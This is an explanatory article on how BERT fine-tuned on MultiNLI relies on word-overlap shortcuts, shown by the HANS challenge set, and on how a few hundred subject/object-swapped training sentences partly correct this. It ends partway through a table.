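# Syntactic data augmentation with small targeted sets as a remedy for shortcut heuristics in language models

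## What is a spurious heuristic, and how can one tell that a model uses it?

Syntactic data augmentation is a method for correcting language models that judge sentences by a shortcut. A model trained on a language task often learns a rule that works on most of its training examples but fails on the rest, for instance that one sentence follows from another if their words match. The method adds to the training data a few hundred constructed examples on which the rule gives the wrong answer. These are usually ordinary sentences with their grammar rearranged, so that "The lawyer saw the actor" is paired with "The actor saw the lawyer" and labelled "does not follow". Most of the early experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and centre on one task, one training set and one model, BERT.

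### The task, the training set and the model

The task is natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, *contradiction* means it is false whenever the premise is true, and *neutral* covers everything else. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the training set used in most of the experiments, MultiNLI (MNLI in later papers). They took premises from ten kinds of English text, including telephone calls and travel guides, and asked crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each premise, one that is definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one that is definitely incorrect. For the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", a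 worker's incorrect sentence was "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." The training portion has 392,702 pairs.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the neural network of the same name, which is trained in two stages. Pretraining uses about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The network learns to predict the 15% of word pieces that are hidden, using the words on either side, and to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Fine-tuning then adds a single output layer and adjusts all the weights on labelled examples of one task. The smaller version, BERT-base, reached 84.6% accuracy on MNLI test pairs from the genres it had trained on, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier system.

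### Why training leaves the shortcut in place

A heuristic, in this literature, is a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but is not valid for the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word "shortcut" for a rule that does well on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, but badly on data that differ from them systematically. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learned to classify by position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Crowd workers wrote the MNLI test set in the same way as the training set, so BERT's score of 84% on it does not show whether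 the model learned the task or relied on heuristics.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed three heuristics that a model might learn from MNLI, and counted the training pairs that support and contradict each.

| Heuristic | Rule | A pair on which the rule fails | MNLI pairs in support | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
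| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap, so the counts in each row include those in the row below. A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases within phrases. Every complete phrase is an unbroken run of words, and every unbroken run consists of words from the premise. "The actor danced" is an unbroken run in its premise but not a phrase, because "the actor" belongs with "near", so it fits the subsequence heuristic but not the constituent heuristic.

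Training does little to discourage the rule because the pairs on which it could be corrected contribute very little to the loss. Fine-tuning lowers the average cross-entropy loss, which is the mean of −log *p*(correct label) over all training pairs. In 2,419 MNLI pairs every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and "entailment" is the correct label for 89% of them. A model that ignores grammar and assigns entailment a probability of 0.89 on each of these pairs has an average loss on them of about 0.34 (in natural logarithms, and treating the other two labels as one). Averaged over all 392,702 training pairs, this contributes roughly 0.002 to the loss, compared with a loss of 1.10 for blind guessing among three labels. Even a perfect grasp of who did what to whom in these pairs could therefore lower the overall loss by only about 0.002.

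Only about half of the 261 contradicting pairs are clear evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can handle these by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, while keeping the first. The remaining 128 pairs, about one in 3,000, require attention to structure: "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

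The imbalance probably comes from how people wrote the data. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed a sentence that was definitely correct. The pattern extends well beyond pairs with complete overlap, which make up only 0.6% of the training set. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, examined a sample of 5,000 MNLI training pairs with equal numbers of the three labels. When the two sentences shared more than half of their words (counted against the shorter sentence), the label was entailment 54% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The training data therefore contain many pairs that weakly link overlap to entailment, but almost none with complete overlap and a different label.

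Scarce counterexamples may not fully explain why models rely on shortcuts. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli and colleagues study a linear classification task in which one feature determines the label perfectly, so a model could reach zero loss without the shortcut. They prove that ordinary gradient descent still produces a model that depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature, because it favours the solution with the widest margin between the classes. Two theoretical papers from June 2026 examine how this reliance develops during training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) presents an analysis in which the model learns the spurious feature faster than the real one early in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026)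 proves that, in a two-layer network, the spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. All three results concern models far simpler than BERT, but they are a reason not to assume that including a few counterexamples will be enough to prevent a model from relying on a shortcut.

### In what sense word overlap is spurious

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the everyday meaning of a spurious correlation as a feature "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". *Competency Problems* (Gardner et al., 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious in a language task, because meaning depends on how features combine.

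Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that this lumps together two different things. They borrow a pair of measures from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature, in an example that has both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature into an example which has neither would produce the label.

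A film director's name in a review is far from necessary or sufficient for the review to be favourable, so a model that judges whether reviews are favourable should ignore it. Word overlap can be close to necessary for entailment, though it is not sufficient. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but swapping in almost any other word, as in "The teacher paid the doctor", destroys the entailment.

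A model that did not use word overlap at all would be bad at NLI. I think the error is treating overlap as sufficient, so a repair should produce a model that also uses word order and grammatical role.

### A test that the heuristic must fail

To test whether models had learned the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). A model that relies on a given heuristic will fail on part of such a set. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each of the 30 templates with words 1,000 times, producing 30,000 sentence pairs. One subsequence template pairs "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" with "The [second noun] [verb]", which gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the false inference "The actor ran". The heuristics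 form a hierarchy, but McCoy and colleagues kept its levels separate, so no lexical overlap item is also a subsequence item, and no subsequence item is also a constituent item.

HANS controls for two other explanations of a model's right or wrong answers. The first is plausibility. If a set paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books do not read. HANS therefore uses a vocabulary in which every noun is a sensible subject for every verb and a sensible object for every transitive verb, and the words that had to be added were checked by hand. The second is unfamiliarity with how a verb is used. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a reader must know that "believe" can take a whole clause to see why. HANS therefore uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times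 in the MNLI training set in each construction the item depends on.

HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, because the line between neutral and contradiction is unclear for sentences like these. An example is the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". Strictly, the pair is neutral, since the actor may have helped too. But the premise suggests that the help went one way, so a crowd worker could reasonably label the pair a contradiction. HANS therefore merges both labels into *non-entailment*. Models trained on MNLI are scored by taking their highest-scoring label and then converting it to one of the two HANS labels. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities instead made little difference, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability. Retraining on MNLI with the labels already merged also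 gave similar results.

The difference in accuracy between the two halves of such a test shows whether a model uses the heuristics. A model that always follows them scores 100% where the answer is entailment and 0% where it is not, so its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing would give.

### What BERT did

BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, came close to that pattern. It scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the HANS pairs where the right answer is entailment, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent. On the non-entailment pairs, where chance is 50%, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% respectively. The three older architectures in the same experiment were no better overall.

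Accuracy varied widely between the templates behind these averages. Within lexical overlap, BERT correctly rejected 39% of the pairs built on a conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists") and 25% of those with a prepositional phrase. It scored 0% on passives and also on subject/object swaps, the simplest case, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" with "The artist mentioned the senators". For conditional sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", BERT recognised about half the time that the sentence leaves open whether the senators ran, but almost never that it also leaves open whether the professors recommended the doctor.

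These figures describe one fine-tuned copy of the model, and its 0% on swaps is at the bottom of the range across copies. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI and found accuracies on the swap template from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Accuracy on the whole of HANS has been more stable. The six figures from 2019 average 55%, and Ravuru and Srivastava obtained 52.4% with a plain BERT baseline seven years after HANS appeared.

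### What people did

We could learn little about models from HANS if people also failed it. McCoy and colleagues gave 200 crowd workers 57 HANS items each, mixed with ten control questions that had obvious answers. They excluded the 105 workers who missed a control question. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%.

HANS is harder than MNLI for people who answer quickly. In an earlier study by Nangia and Bowman, workers from the same platform reached 92% on MNLI. Some of the difficulty is known from psychology, where people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" sometimes report afterwards that Jerry played the violin.

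The distribution of the human errors is more informative than the overall scores. The crowd workers scored 75% where the answer was entailment and 77% where it was not. Someone who answered by matching words would do very well on the first kind and very badly on the second, as BERT did. The workers made mistakes about equally often on both, which suggests inattention or difficulty parsing the sentences rather than use of the three heuristics. The screening does not explain this balance, because a person who relied on word matching could have passed both kinds of control, which were identical sentences and plain negations ("The doctor did not see the lawyer").

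### From a failed test to a cause

Joshi and colleagues caution that BERT's pattern of errors may not prove that it uses the overlap heuristic. To change the right answer while keeping the overlap, the maker of a challenge set has to change something else, and that change may cause the model's errors. Many HANS items use passives or adverbs like "probably" in combinations that are rare in MNLI. Joshi and colleagues therefore collected a second test set from the MNLI development set, using pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. In their tests, BERT-base scored 82.5% on the non-entailment pairs of this set, compared with 12.9% on those of HANS.

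This large gap means that the HANS figures overstate how often the heuristic misleads BERT on ordinary text. The second test is less strict, though, because it allows a six-word hypothesis to contain one new word. If that word is "not", the model can use it as another cue. BERT can also fail on natural pairs that lack such a cue. In one MNLI premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud; the hypothesis swaps the two animals. All 100 models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained misclassified this pair.

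A more direct check is to edit the word overlap out of a pair and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite MNLI pairs to remove the overlap while keeping the correct label, and a second model checked the result. BERT's probability for entailment fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the measure of overlap. In a human audit, 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs had kept their label, so faulty edits account for some of the drop. Ravuru and Srivastava also treat the figures as upper bounds, since an edit never changes one property alone. Even so, the drop is evidence that BERT uses overlap, not just that overlap correlates with the label in the data. A model does not always use such a correlation. In MNLI, pairs with "there", "is" or "was" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis are disproportionately labelled contradiction,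 but removing this pattern changed BERT's predictions and not those of RoBERTa, a later model of the same family.

The evidence suggests that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI relies on word overlap, mildly for everyday sentence pairs and almost completely for unfamiliar constructions where it has no other cue to use. This does not settle whether BERT lacks the grammatical knowledge to do better. Yoav Goldberg had found in 2019 that the same pretrained BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires it to tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues inferred that BERT most likely had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI how that information bears on inference. When they added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%, but a model could achieve that by memorising the templates.

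## How are a few hundred corrective sentences made, and what did they do to BERT?

Training BERT on the HANS templates had not shown how many counterexamples a model needs, or whether it can learn from counterexamples that look different from the test items. To investigate both questions, Min and colleagues (2020) added at most 1,215 sentence pairs to MNLI, all made from sentences already in it. The most successful set used only one grammatical change, swapping the subject and object. It raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs that HANS labels non-entailment from 28% to 73%.

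### Two explanations for the failure

The experiment tested two competing explanations of why BERT fails on HANS. Under the *missed connection hypothesis*, BERT extracts the relevant grammatical structure but does not use it for inference, because so few MNLI pairs show how structure affects the answer. Under the *representational inadequacy hypothesis*, BERT did not learn to represent some of that structure in pretraining, so it would have to learn this in fine-tuning.

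The two accounts lead to different predictions about set size and transfer. If BERT lacks only the connection between structure and the task, a small set of examples of one construction should teach it that the task depends on structure, and accuracy should also rise on constructions absent from the set. If BERT lacks the structure itself, it must learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, so it would need larger sets, and training on one construction would do little for the others. The first account could be true of some constructions and the second of others.

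There was already some reason to favour the missed connection. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) had independently reached the same diagnosis, calling BERT's errors on HANS a "teaching failure" of fine-tuning on MNLI. The grammatical information BERT gains in pretraining also survives that fine-tuning. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) tested this with probes, small models trained to read grammatical structure off a network's internal vectors. The probes did slightly worse after fine-tuning on MNLI, but the effect was about as small as the difference between two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. However, a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information.

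### Earlier attempts

Other researchers had already added corrective examples to NLI training data, in much larger numbers. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, used comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man", where swapping the two nouns turns an entailment into a contradiction. Their model, InferSent, was trained on SNLI (an older set of about 550,000 pairs based on image captions) and scored 45% on the comparisons. After they retrained it from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs, it scored over 99% on new comparisons and stayed at 85% on SNLI. When they instead trained the finished model further on comparisons alone, it learned them equally well, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 85% to 56%. This supports mixing corrective examples into the original data, as Min and colleagues later did.

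Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, came closer to the 2020 method. They added to SNLI about 130,000 pairs with a passive hypothesis and 39,000 with a "passive reversal", in which the subject and object had also changed places. For example, their program turned "A woman is using a large umbrella" into "A woman is being used by a large umbrella" and labelled the pair a contradiction. Accuracy on the reversals rose from 1% to 98% in one of their three models and from 5% to 99% in another. But a classifier given only the hypothesis also recognised 96% of the reversals, because so many of them are absurd. A model can therefore learn to reject such sentences without comparing them with the premise.

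Both studies tested the models on the same kinds of pairs they had added, so neither could show whether the training affected other constructions, which is what the two hypotheses disagree about.

### Making the sentences

MNLI includes a machine-generated parse tree for every sentence. Min and colleagues used these trees to find and transform suitable sentences automatically, in five steps.

1. **Find transitive clauses.** The program looks for main clauses whose verb phrase has exactly one noun phrase directly under it, which means a subject, a verb and a single object. It skips the telephone conversations, where the data are noisier.
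2. **Filter them.** The subject and object must both be full noun phrases, so clauses with a personal pronoun such as "me" drop out. So do clauses whose verb is "be" or "have". Swapping the two sides of "be" often changes nothing: "The winner is Smith" and "Smith is the winner" report the same fact.
3. **Transform them.** *Inversion* exchanges the subject and the object, which normally changes the meaning. *Passivization* turns "The detective followed the suspect" into "The suspect was followed by the detective", which describes the same event.
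4. **Fix the agreement.** The verb keeps its tense but takes the form that its new subject requires. "The movie stars Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise" becomes "Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise star the movie".
5. **Choose a premise and assign the label.** The label follows from the transformation, and no person checks it.

The last step has two versions. The *original premise* version keeps the source pair's premise, *p*, and transforms its hypothesis, *h*. For inversion, this version can use only source pairs labelled entailment, because the new pair's "non-entailment" label could otherwise be wrong. For example, if *p* is "The actor saw the lawyer" and *h* is "The lawyer saw the actor", the source pair is a non-entailment, but inverting *h* gives back *p*, which *p* entails.

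The *transformed hypothesis* version discards the original premise *p*. It uses the original hypothesis *h* as the new premise and the transformed *h* as the new hypothesis. The label of the source pair therefore no longer matters, and any collection of parsed sentences could replace the NLI dataset.

One MNLI pair, labelled entailment, has the premise *p* "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis *h* "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". It yields the following training examples.

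| Condition | Premise | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | *p* | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | non-entailment |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | *h* | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | non-entailment |
| Passivization, original premise | *p* | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | entailment (same as source) |
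| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | *h* | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | entailment |
| Passivization of the inverted sentence, transformed hypothesis | *h* | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos. | non-entailment |
| Random shuffling | *p* scrambled: are collection. small El this in 16 There Grecos | *h* scrambled: collection This Grecos El small 16 contains. | random |

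Min and colleagues also made a combined set, half inversion and half passivization, and separate sets of only the entailed and only the non-entailed passives. The shuffled pairs are a control, because they might have taught BERT, without any grammar, that it can't draw reliable inferences from a sentence if it ignores word order.

The inversion row with a transformed hypothesis contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic more directly than the row with the original premise, because its two sentences consist of the same words apart from an occasional verb ending. With the original premise, the hypothesis can include words that the premise lacks, here "contain", so a model that relies on complete overlap has less reason to predict entailment.

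Hand-written rules are still useful now that language models can write training data, because pairs of this kind seldom turn up unless someone sets out to make them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, rewrite MNLI pairs without changing their labels, under 12 different instructions, one of which was to increase the word overlap. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailment pairs with complete overlap. The model may be able to write such pairs if asked, which none of the instructions did, but general rewriting left the same gap in the data as the crowd workers had.

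### Errors in the added data

The program makes two kinds of mistake, and Min and colleagues accepted both. It produces some strange sentences, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage" from "The carriage made a lot of noise". It also mislabels some pairs. If the buyer met the seller, then the seller very probably met the buyer, yet the program labels this pair neutral. Kim and colleagues had filtered out reciprocal verbs such as "meet" and "kiss" for this reason. Min and colleagues left them in and defended this by noting that accuracy on MNLI did not drop. They did not count the wrong labels or try a cleaned version, so a cleaner set might have worked better on HANS.

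The strange sentences are a bigger problem for interpreting the results. "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" is as absurd as the umbrella using the woman, and BERT could learn to reject such sentences just because they are absurd. But that wouldn't help on HANS, where every noun makes sense as either the subject or the object of the verbs around it, so any improvement there must come from something else.

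### Set sizes, runs and baseline

There were three set sizes: 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs. The largest is the number of pairs that inversion with the original premise could extract from MNLI, and Min and colleagues held the other methods to the same limit. The sizes correspond to 0.03%, 0.10% and 0.31% of the 392,702 training pairs. (Their paper gives the size of MNLI as 297,000, which would make the largest set 0.41%.)

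Even so, the added pairs are numerous compared with the counterexamples already in MNLI. If every inverted pair counts as a further case of complete overlap, adding 405 reduces the share of entailments among such pairs from 89% to 76%, and adding 1,215 reduces it to 59%. Separating the entailments from the rest could lower a model's average loss by about 0.002 without the added pairs, 0.004 with 405 of them, and 0.006 with 1,215. Because entailment is still the most common label in all three cases, a model that ignored word order would still do best by answering "entailment" every time. If BERT changes its answers, it must therefore be distinguishing between the pairs in some way.

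Min and colleagues added each set to the MNLI training data separately and trained BERT-base on the mixture for three epochs (passes through the data). They repeated this with five random seeds for each method and size, except for inversion with a transformed hypothesis, where they used 15. The seeds changed the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The researchers drew each set only once and reused it for every seed, so the results do not show how much depends on which 405 sentences the program picks.

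The baseline was the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned on MNLI alone. These copies averaged 28% accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with individual copies between 5% and 55%. Later reruns of plain BERT scored lower, so the 28% baseline is, if anything, high. Ravuru and Srivastava found 9.5% on the same pairs, averaged over three seeds. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, followed the 2020 setup and obtained 52% on HANS as a whole over ten runs, against 57% for the 100 copies. Their models answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the HANS items.

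### What the swapped sentences changed

The table shows mean accuracy, in percent, for inversion with a transformed hypothesis. Chance is 50% on every HANS row.

| Test | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| **HANS, correct answer non-entailment** | | | | |
| Lexical overlap, all | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| – subject/object swap | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
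| – prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| – relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| – conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| – passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Subsequence, all | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Constituent, all | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| **HANS, correct answer entailment** | | | | |
| Lexical overlap, all | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence, all | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent, all | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
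| **HANS overall** | 57 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

The added pairs did not lower accuracy on MNLI. On HANS, the clearest gain was on the subject/object swap, the construction that the added pairs teach, where accuracy rose from 19% to 100% with 405 examples. The HANS swaps are short template sentences about senators and artists, whereas the added pairs came from fiction, government reports and other real text, so BERT cannot have reached 100% by memorising vocabulary or templates. With 101 examples it scored 53%, close to chance, and Min and colleagues concluded that about a hundred are too few to teach BERT that subjects and objects are not interchangeable. Increasing the number of examples from 405 to 1,215 raised accuracy on some constructions and lowered it on others.

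Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added examples did not target. One HANS item with a relative clause pairs the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" with the hypothesis "The banker called the tourists". BERT correctly rejected 33% of such hypotheses before augmentation and 83% after. For items with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" paired with "The doctors saw the manager", the figure rose from 41% to 89%.

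Alongside these gains, accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on the overlap pairs where the hypothesis does follow from the premise. The largest drop, from 100% to 67%, was on valid passives, such as inferring "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists". Accuracy also fell from 83% to 66% on valid inferences that shorten the premise, such as inferring "The secretaries saw the actors" from "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors".

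Min and colleagues note that the best model was about equally accurate on the two kinds of overlap pair, 77% and 73%, and take this as a sign that it had not adopted the heuristic. By the same standard, it still relied on the other two heuristics, with accuracies of 85% and 23% on subsequence pairs and 97% and 18% on constituent pairs. Overall accuracy on HANS rose by only five or six points because the large gain was confined to one of its six parts, and accuracy fell noticeably on two of the others.

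### Why the other sets did less

No other set did as well on the non-entailed overlap pairs. The figures are again mean accuracies in percent. With no added pairs, the mean accuracy was 28%.

| Added set | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Inversion, original premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | 41 | 43 | 31 |
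| – entailed passives only | 30 | 20 | 29 |
| – non-entailed passives only | 36 | 45 | 39 |
| Passivization, original premise | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Combined, transformed hypothesis | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Combined, original premise | 42 | 25 | 36 |
| Random shuffling | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Many of the smaller differences in this table are probably noise. The 100 baseline copies had a standard deviation of 12 points, and if the augmented models vary as much, the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 5 points. That may fully explain the rows where a set of 405 does worse than a set of 101. The 71% and 73% for inversion are each averages of 15 runs, and noise of this size is far too small to explain them.

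Shuffling gave no reliable improvement. Min and colleagues infer that the added examples must carry grammatical information. Shuffled text is also easy to recognise, so BERT could learn to treat it as unpredictable without changing how it handles real sentences.

Min and colleagues suggest that passivization had a weak effect because passives contain overt markers, above all the word "by", and BERT may have learned to attend to word order only when one is present. Another possible reason, based on the table of examples, is that a passive hypothesis made from an active premise adds new words ("are", "by", a participle), so the pair lacks complete lexical overlap. Half of the pairs in the transformed-hypothesis set are also entailments, which agree with the heuristic. Even on the HANS passives, BERT scored 1% with the largest passivization set, compared with 13% with the largest inversion set.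 The HANS items run in the opposite direction, from a passive premise to an active hypothesis.

Whether inversion alone is the best choice depends on the measure. Min and colleagues prefer it to the combined set because it gives higher accuracy on non-entailed pairs. But the combined set of 405 examples with a transformed hypothesis reached 65% on HANS overall, two points more than inversion alone at the same size, and Min, Yang and Wein quote this figure for the method five years later. The combined set corrected somewhat fewer overlap errors than inversion (64% against 71%) but did far less damage to valid inferences, with 92% correct on the entailed overlap pairs against 77%. A likely reason is that about a quarter of the combined examples are reordered sentences that do follow from their premises, whereas every example in the inversion set has the answer "no".

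### Which explanation the results support

The results on relative clauses, prepositional phrases and conjunctions favour the missed connection hypothesis. The 405 added pairs made up 0.1% of the training data and covered only one construction, yet accuracy on these three others rose by 24 to 44 points. Min and colleagues contrast this with inoculation, where a model trains on a sample of the challenge set and may learn only what that sample looks like. They conclude that the swapped sentences led BERT to apply abstract syntactic representations it already had.

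They concede that passives do not fit this account. BERT still accepted most of the false inferences from passive sentences, such as inferring "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". They propose that representational inadequacy holds here, meaning that pretraining may not give BERT a strong representation of the passive, so it would have to learn the construction specifically for NLI, from many more examples. BERT-large also had trouble with passives. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, it rejected 30% of the false passive inferences, compared with more than 92% of those in each of the other four overlap constructions. BERT did master the HANS passives when McCoy and colleagues trained it on all 30 templates, with 1,000 examples of each. This agrees with the proposal, but a model that already represented passives well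 and had never needed them for inference might also have learned from those examples.

The passive results can also be explained without assuming a gap in BERT's grammar. In every added swap, the nouns before and after the verb trade places. The HANS examples of false inferences with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions also move at least one noun across the verb. In the false passive inferences, no noun moves: "the senators" come first and "the managers" last in both sentences. A model that had learned to answer "no" whenever a noun crosses the verb would improve on the other four overlap constructions, as BERT did, and would still fail on passives. It would also begin to reject valid passive inferences, where the nouns do trade places, and BERT's accuracy on those fell by a third. Such a rule would use word order without using grammatical roles. It cannot fully explain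 the results, because BERT also became worse at valid inferences in which nothing moves. That decline raises the separate possibility that BERT had simply become more likely to answer "no".

Accuracy barely changed on three of the five subsequence constructions and improved more on the other two. Given "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", for example, BERT still usually inferred that the senator saw the actor (7% correct before, 13% after). On sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not entail "The managers heard the secretary", accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. A rule about nouns crossing the verb cannot explain that gain. On sentences like "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", accuracy rose from 6% to 41% with 405 added examples, but only to 25% with 1,215. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT treats an unbroken run of words from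 the premise separately from looser overlap, and that correcting this would take added examples of that kind. An inverted sentence is never an unbroken run of words from its source, so the added set gives BERT no direct training on these cases.

For the constituent heuristic, the small gain (13% to 18%) is weak evidence about either hypothesis, because these items depend on the meaning of particular words. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail that the artists saw the authors, while "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" does entail that the lawyers advised the manager, even though the two sentences have the same structure. Swapping subjects and objects provides no information about "probably", "unless" or "or", whether or not BERT already represents the syntax.

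### Does the repaired model use its syntax?

Better answers on HANS are indirect evidence that BERT had begun to use its grammatical representations. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) tested for such use more directly in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They trained a probe to predict a sentence's parse tree from BERT's internal vectors, adjusted the vectors until the probe predicted a different parse, and passed them through the rest of the network. If the model relies on the parse, this should change its answer, and it did in a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions.

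The researchers also tested two NLI models, one fine-tuned on MNLI and the other on MNLI plus HANS. On ambiguous sentences written for the test, no intervention shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. They then tried 486 HANS items, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" paired with "The actor danced". The model trained with HANS got 99% of them right, and supplying the correct parse made no significant difference to either model's accuracy.

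The finding applies only indirectly to the 2020 experiment. Tucker and colleagues added HANS itself to the training data, whose templates a model can memorise, and did not test a model trained on a few hundred inverted MNLI sentences. They also note that a null result from a probe is weak evidence, because the model may store the same information in a form the probe does not capture. Still, the finding shows that a model can score high on HANS with no detectable use of syntax. The claim that augmentation made BERT draw on its existing grammar is therefore an inference from the pattern of gains across constructions, and it is weakest where a rule about word order would produce the same pattern.

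Min and colleagues acknowledged that several methods that change the model or the training procedure had scored higher on HANS, but said they aimed to isolate the effect of the training data. They would have preferred a model with a built-in tendency to use syntax even when overlap works well in training, or training sets that cover a wider range of constructions from the start. They recommended using augmentation in the meantime as a simple way to reduce the effect of heuristics that researchers have already identified. Because the transformed-hypothesis method can draw on any text, they also proposed testing much larger sets, but warned that sentences from a different kind of text might lower accuracy on MNLI.

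## Does the model learn the grammatical rule, or only stop trusting the shortcut?

After training on the swapped sentences, BERT rejected many more false inferences, but it also rejected more true ones. It may have started to use grammar to tell true inferences from false ones, or it may tell them apart no better than before and just answer "entailment" less readily when the words match. Either change would raise accuracy on the non-entailment pairs.

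### Better discrimination or a stricter threshold

A simple check is to average the accuracy on true and false pairs. Min and colleagues did not publish this average for each heuristic, so the figures here are calculated from the rounded means in their paper. With 1,215 inverted sentences, the average rises from 62% to 75% for lexical overlap, but only from 52% to 54% for subsequence. On the subsequence pairs, a 14-point loss on true inferences cancels most of the 18-point gain on false ones.

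The average can mislead when a model leans heavily towards one answer, because its score stays near 50% even if it has some ability to tell the pairs apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures the ability and the lean separately. The measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of true pairs called "entailment") − z(share of false pairs called "entailment")

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% has a z of 0, and a share of 84% has a z of about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the model accepts true and false inferences equally often. The average of the two z values measures the lean towards "entailment". Plain BERT accepted 96% of the true overlap pairs and 72% of the false ones, so its d′ is 1.75 − 0.58 = 1.17.

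| HANS pairs | Added to MNLI | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Mean accuracy | d′ | Lean to "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | nothing | 96% | 72% | 62% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
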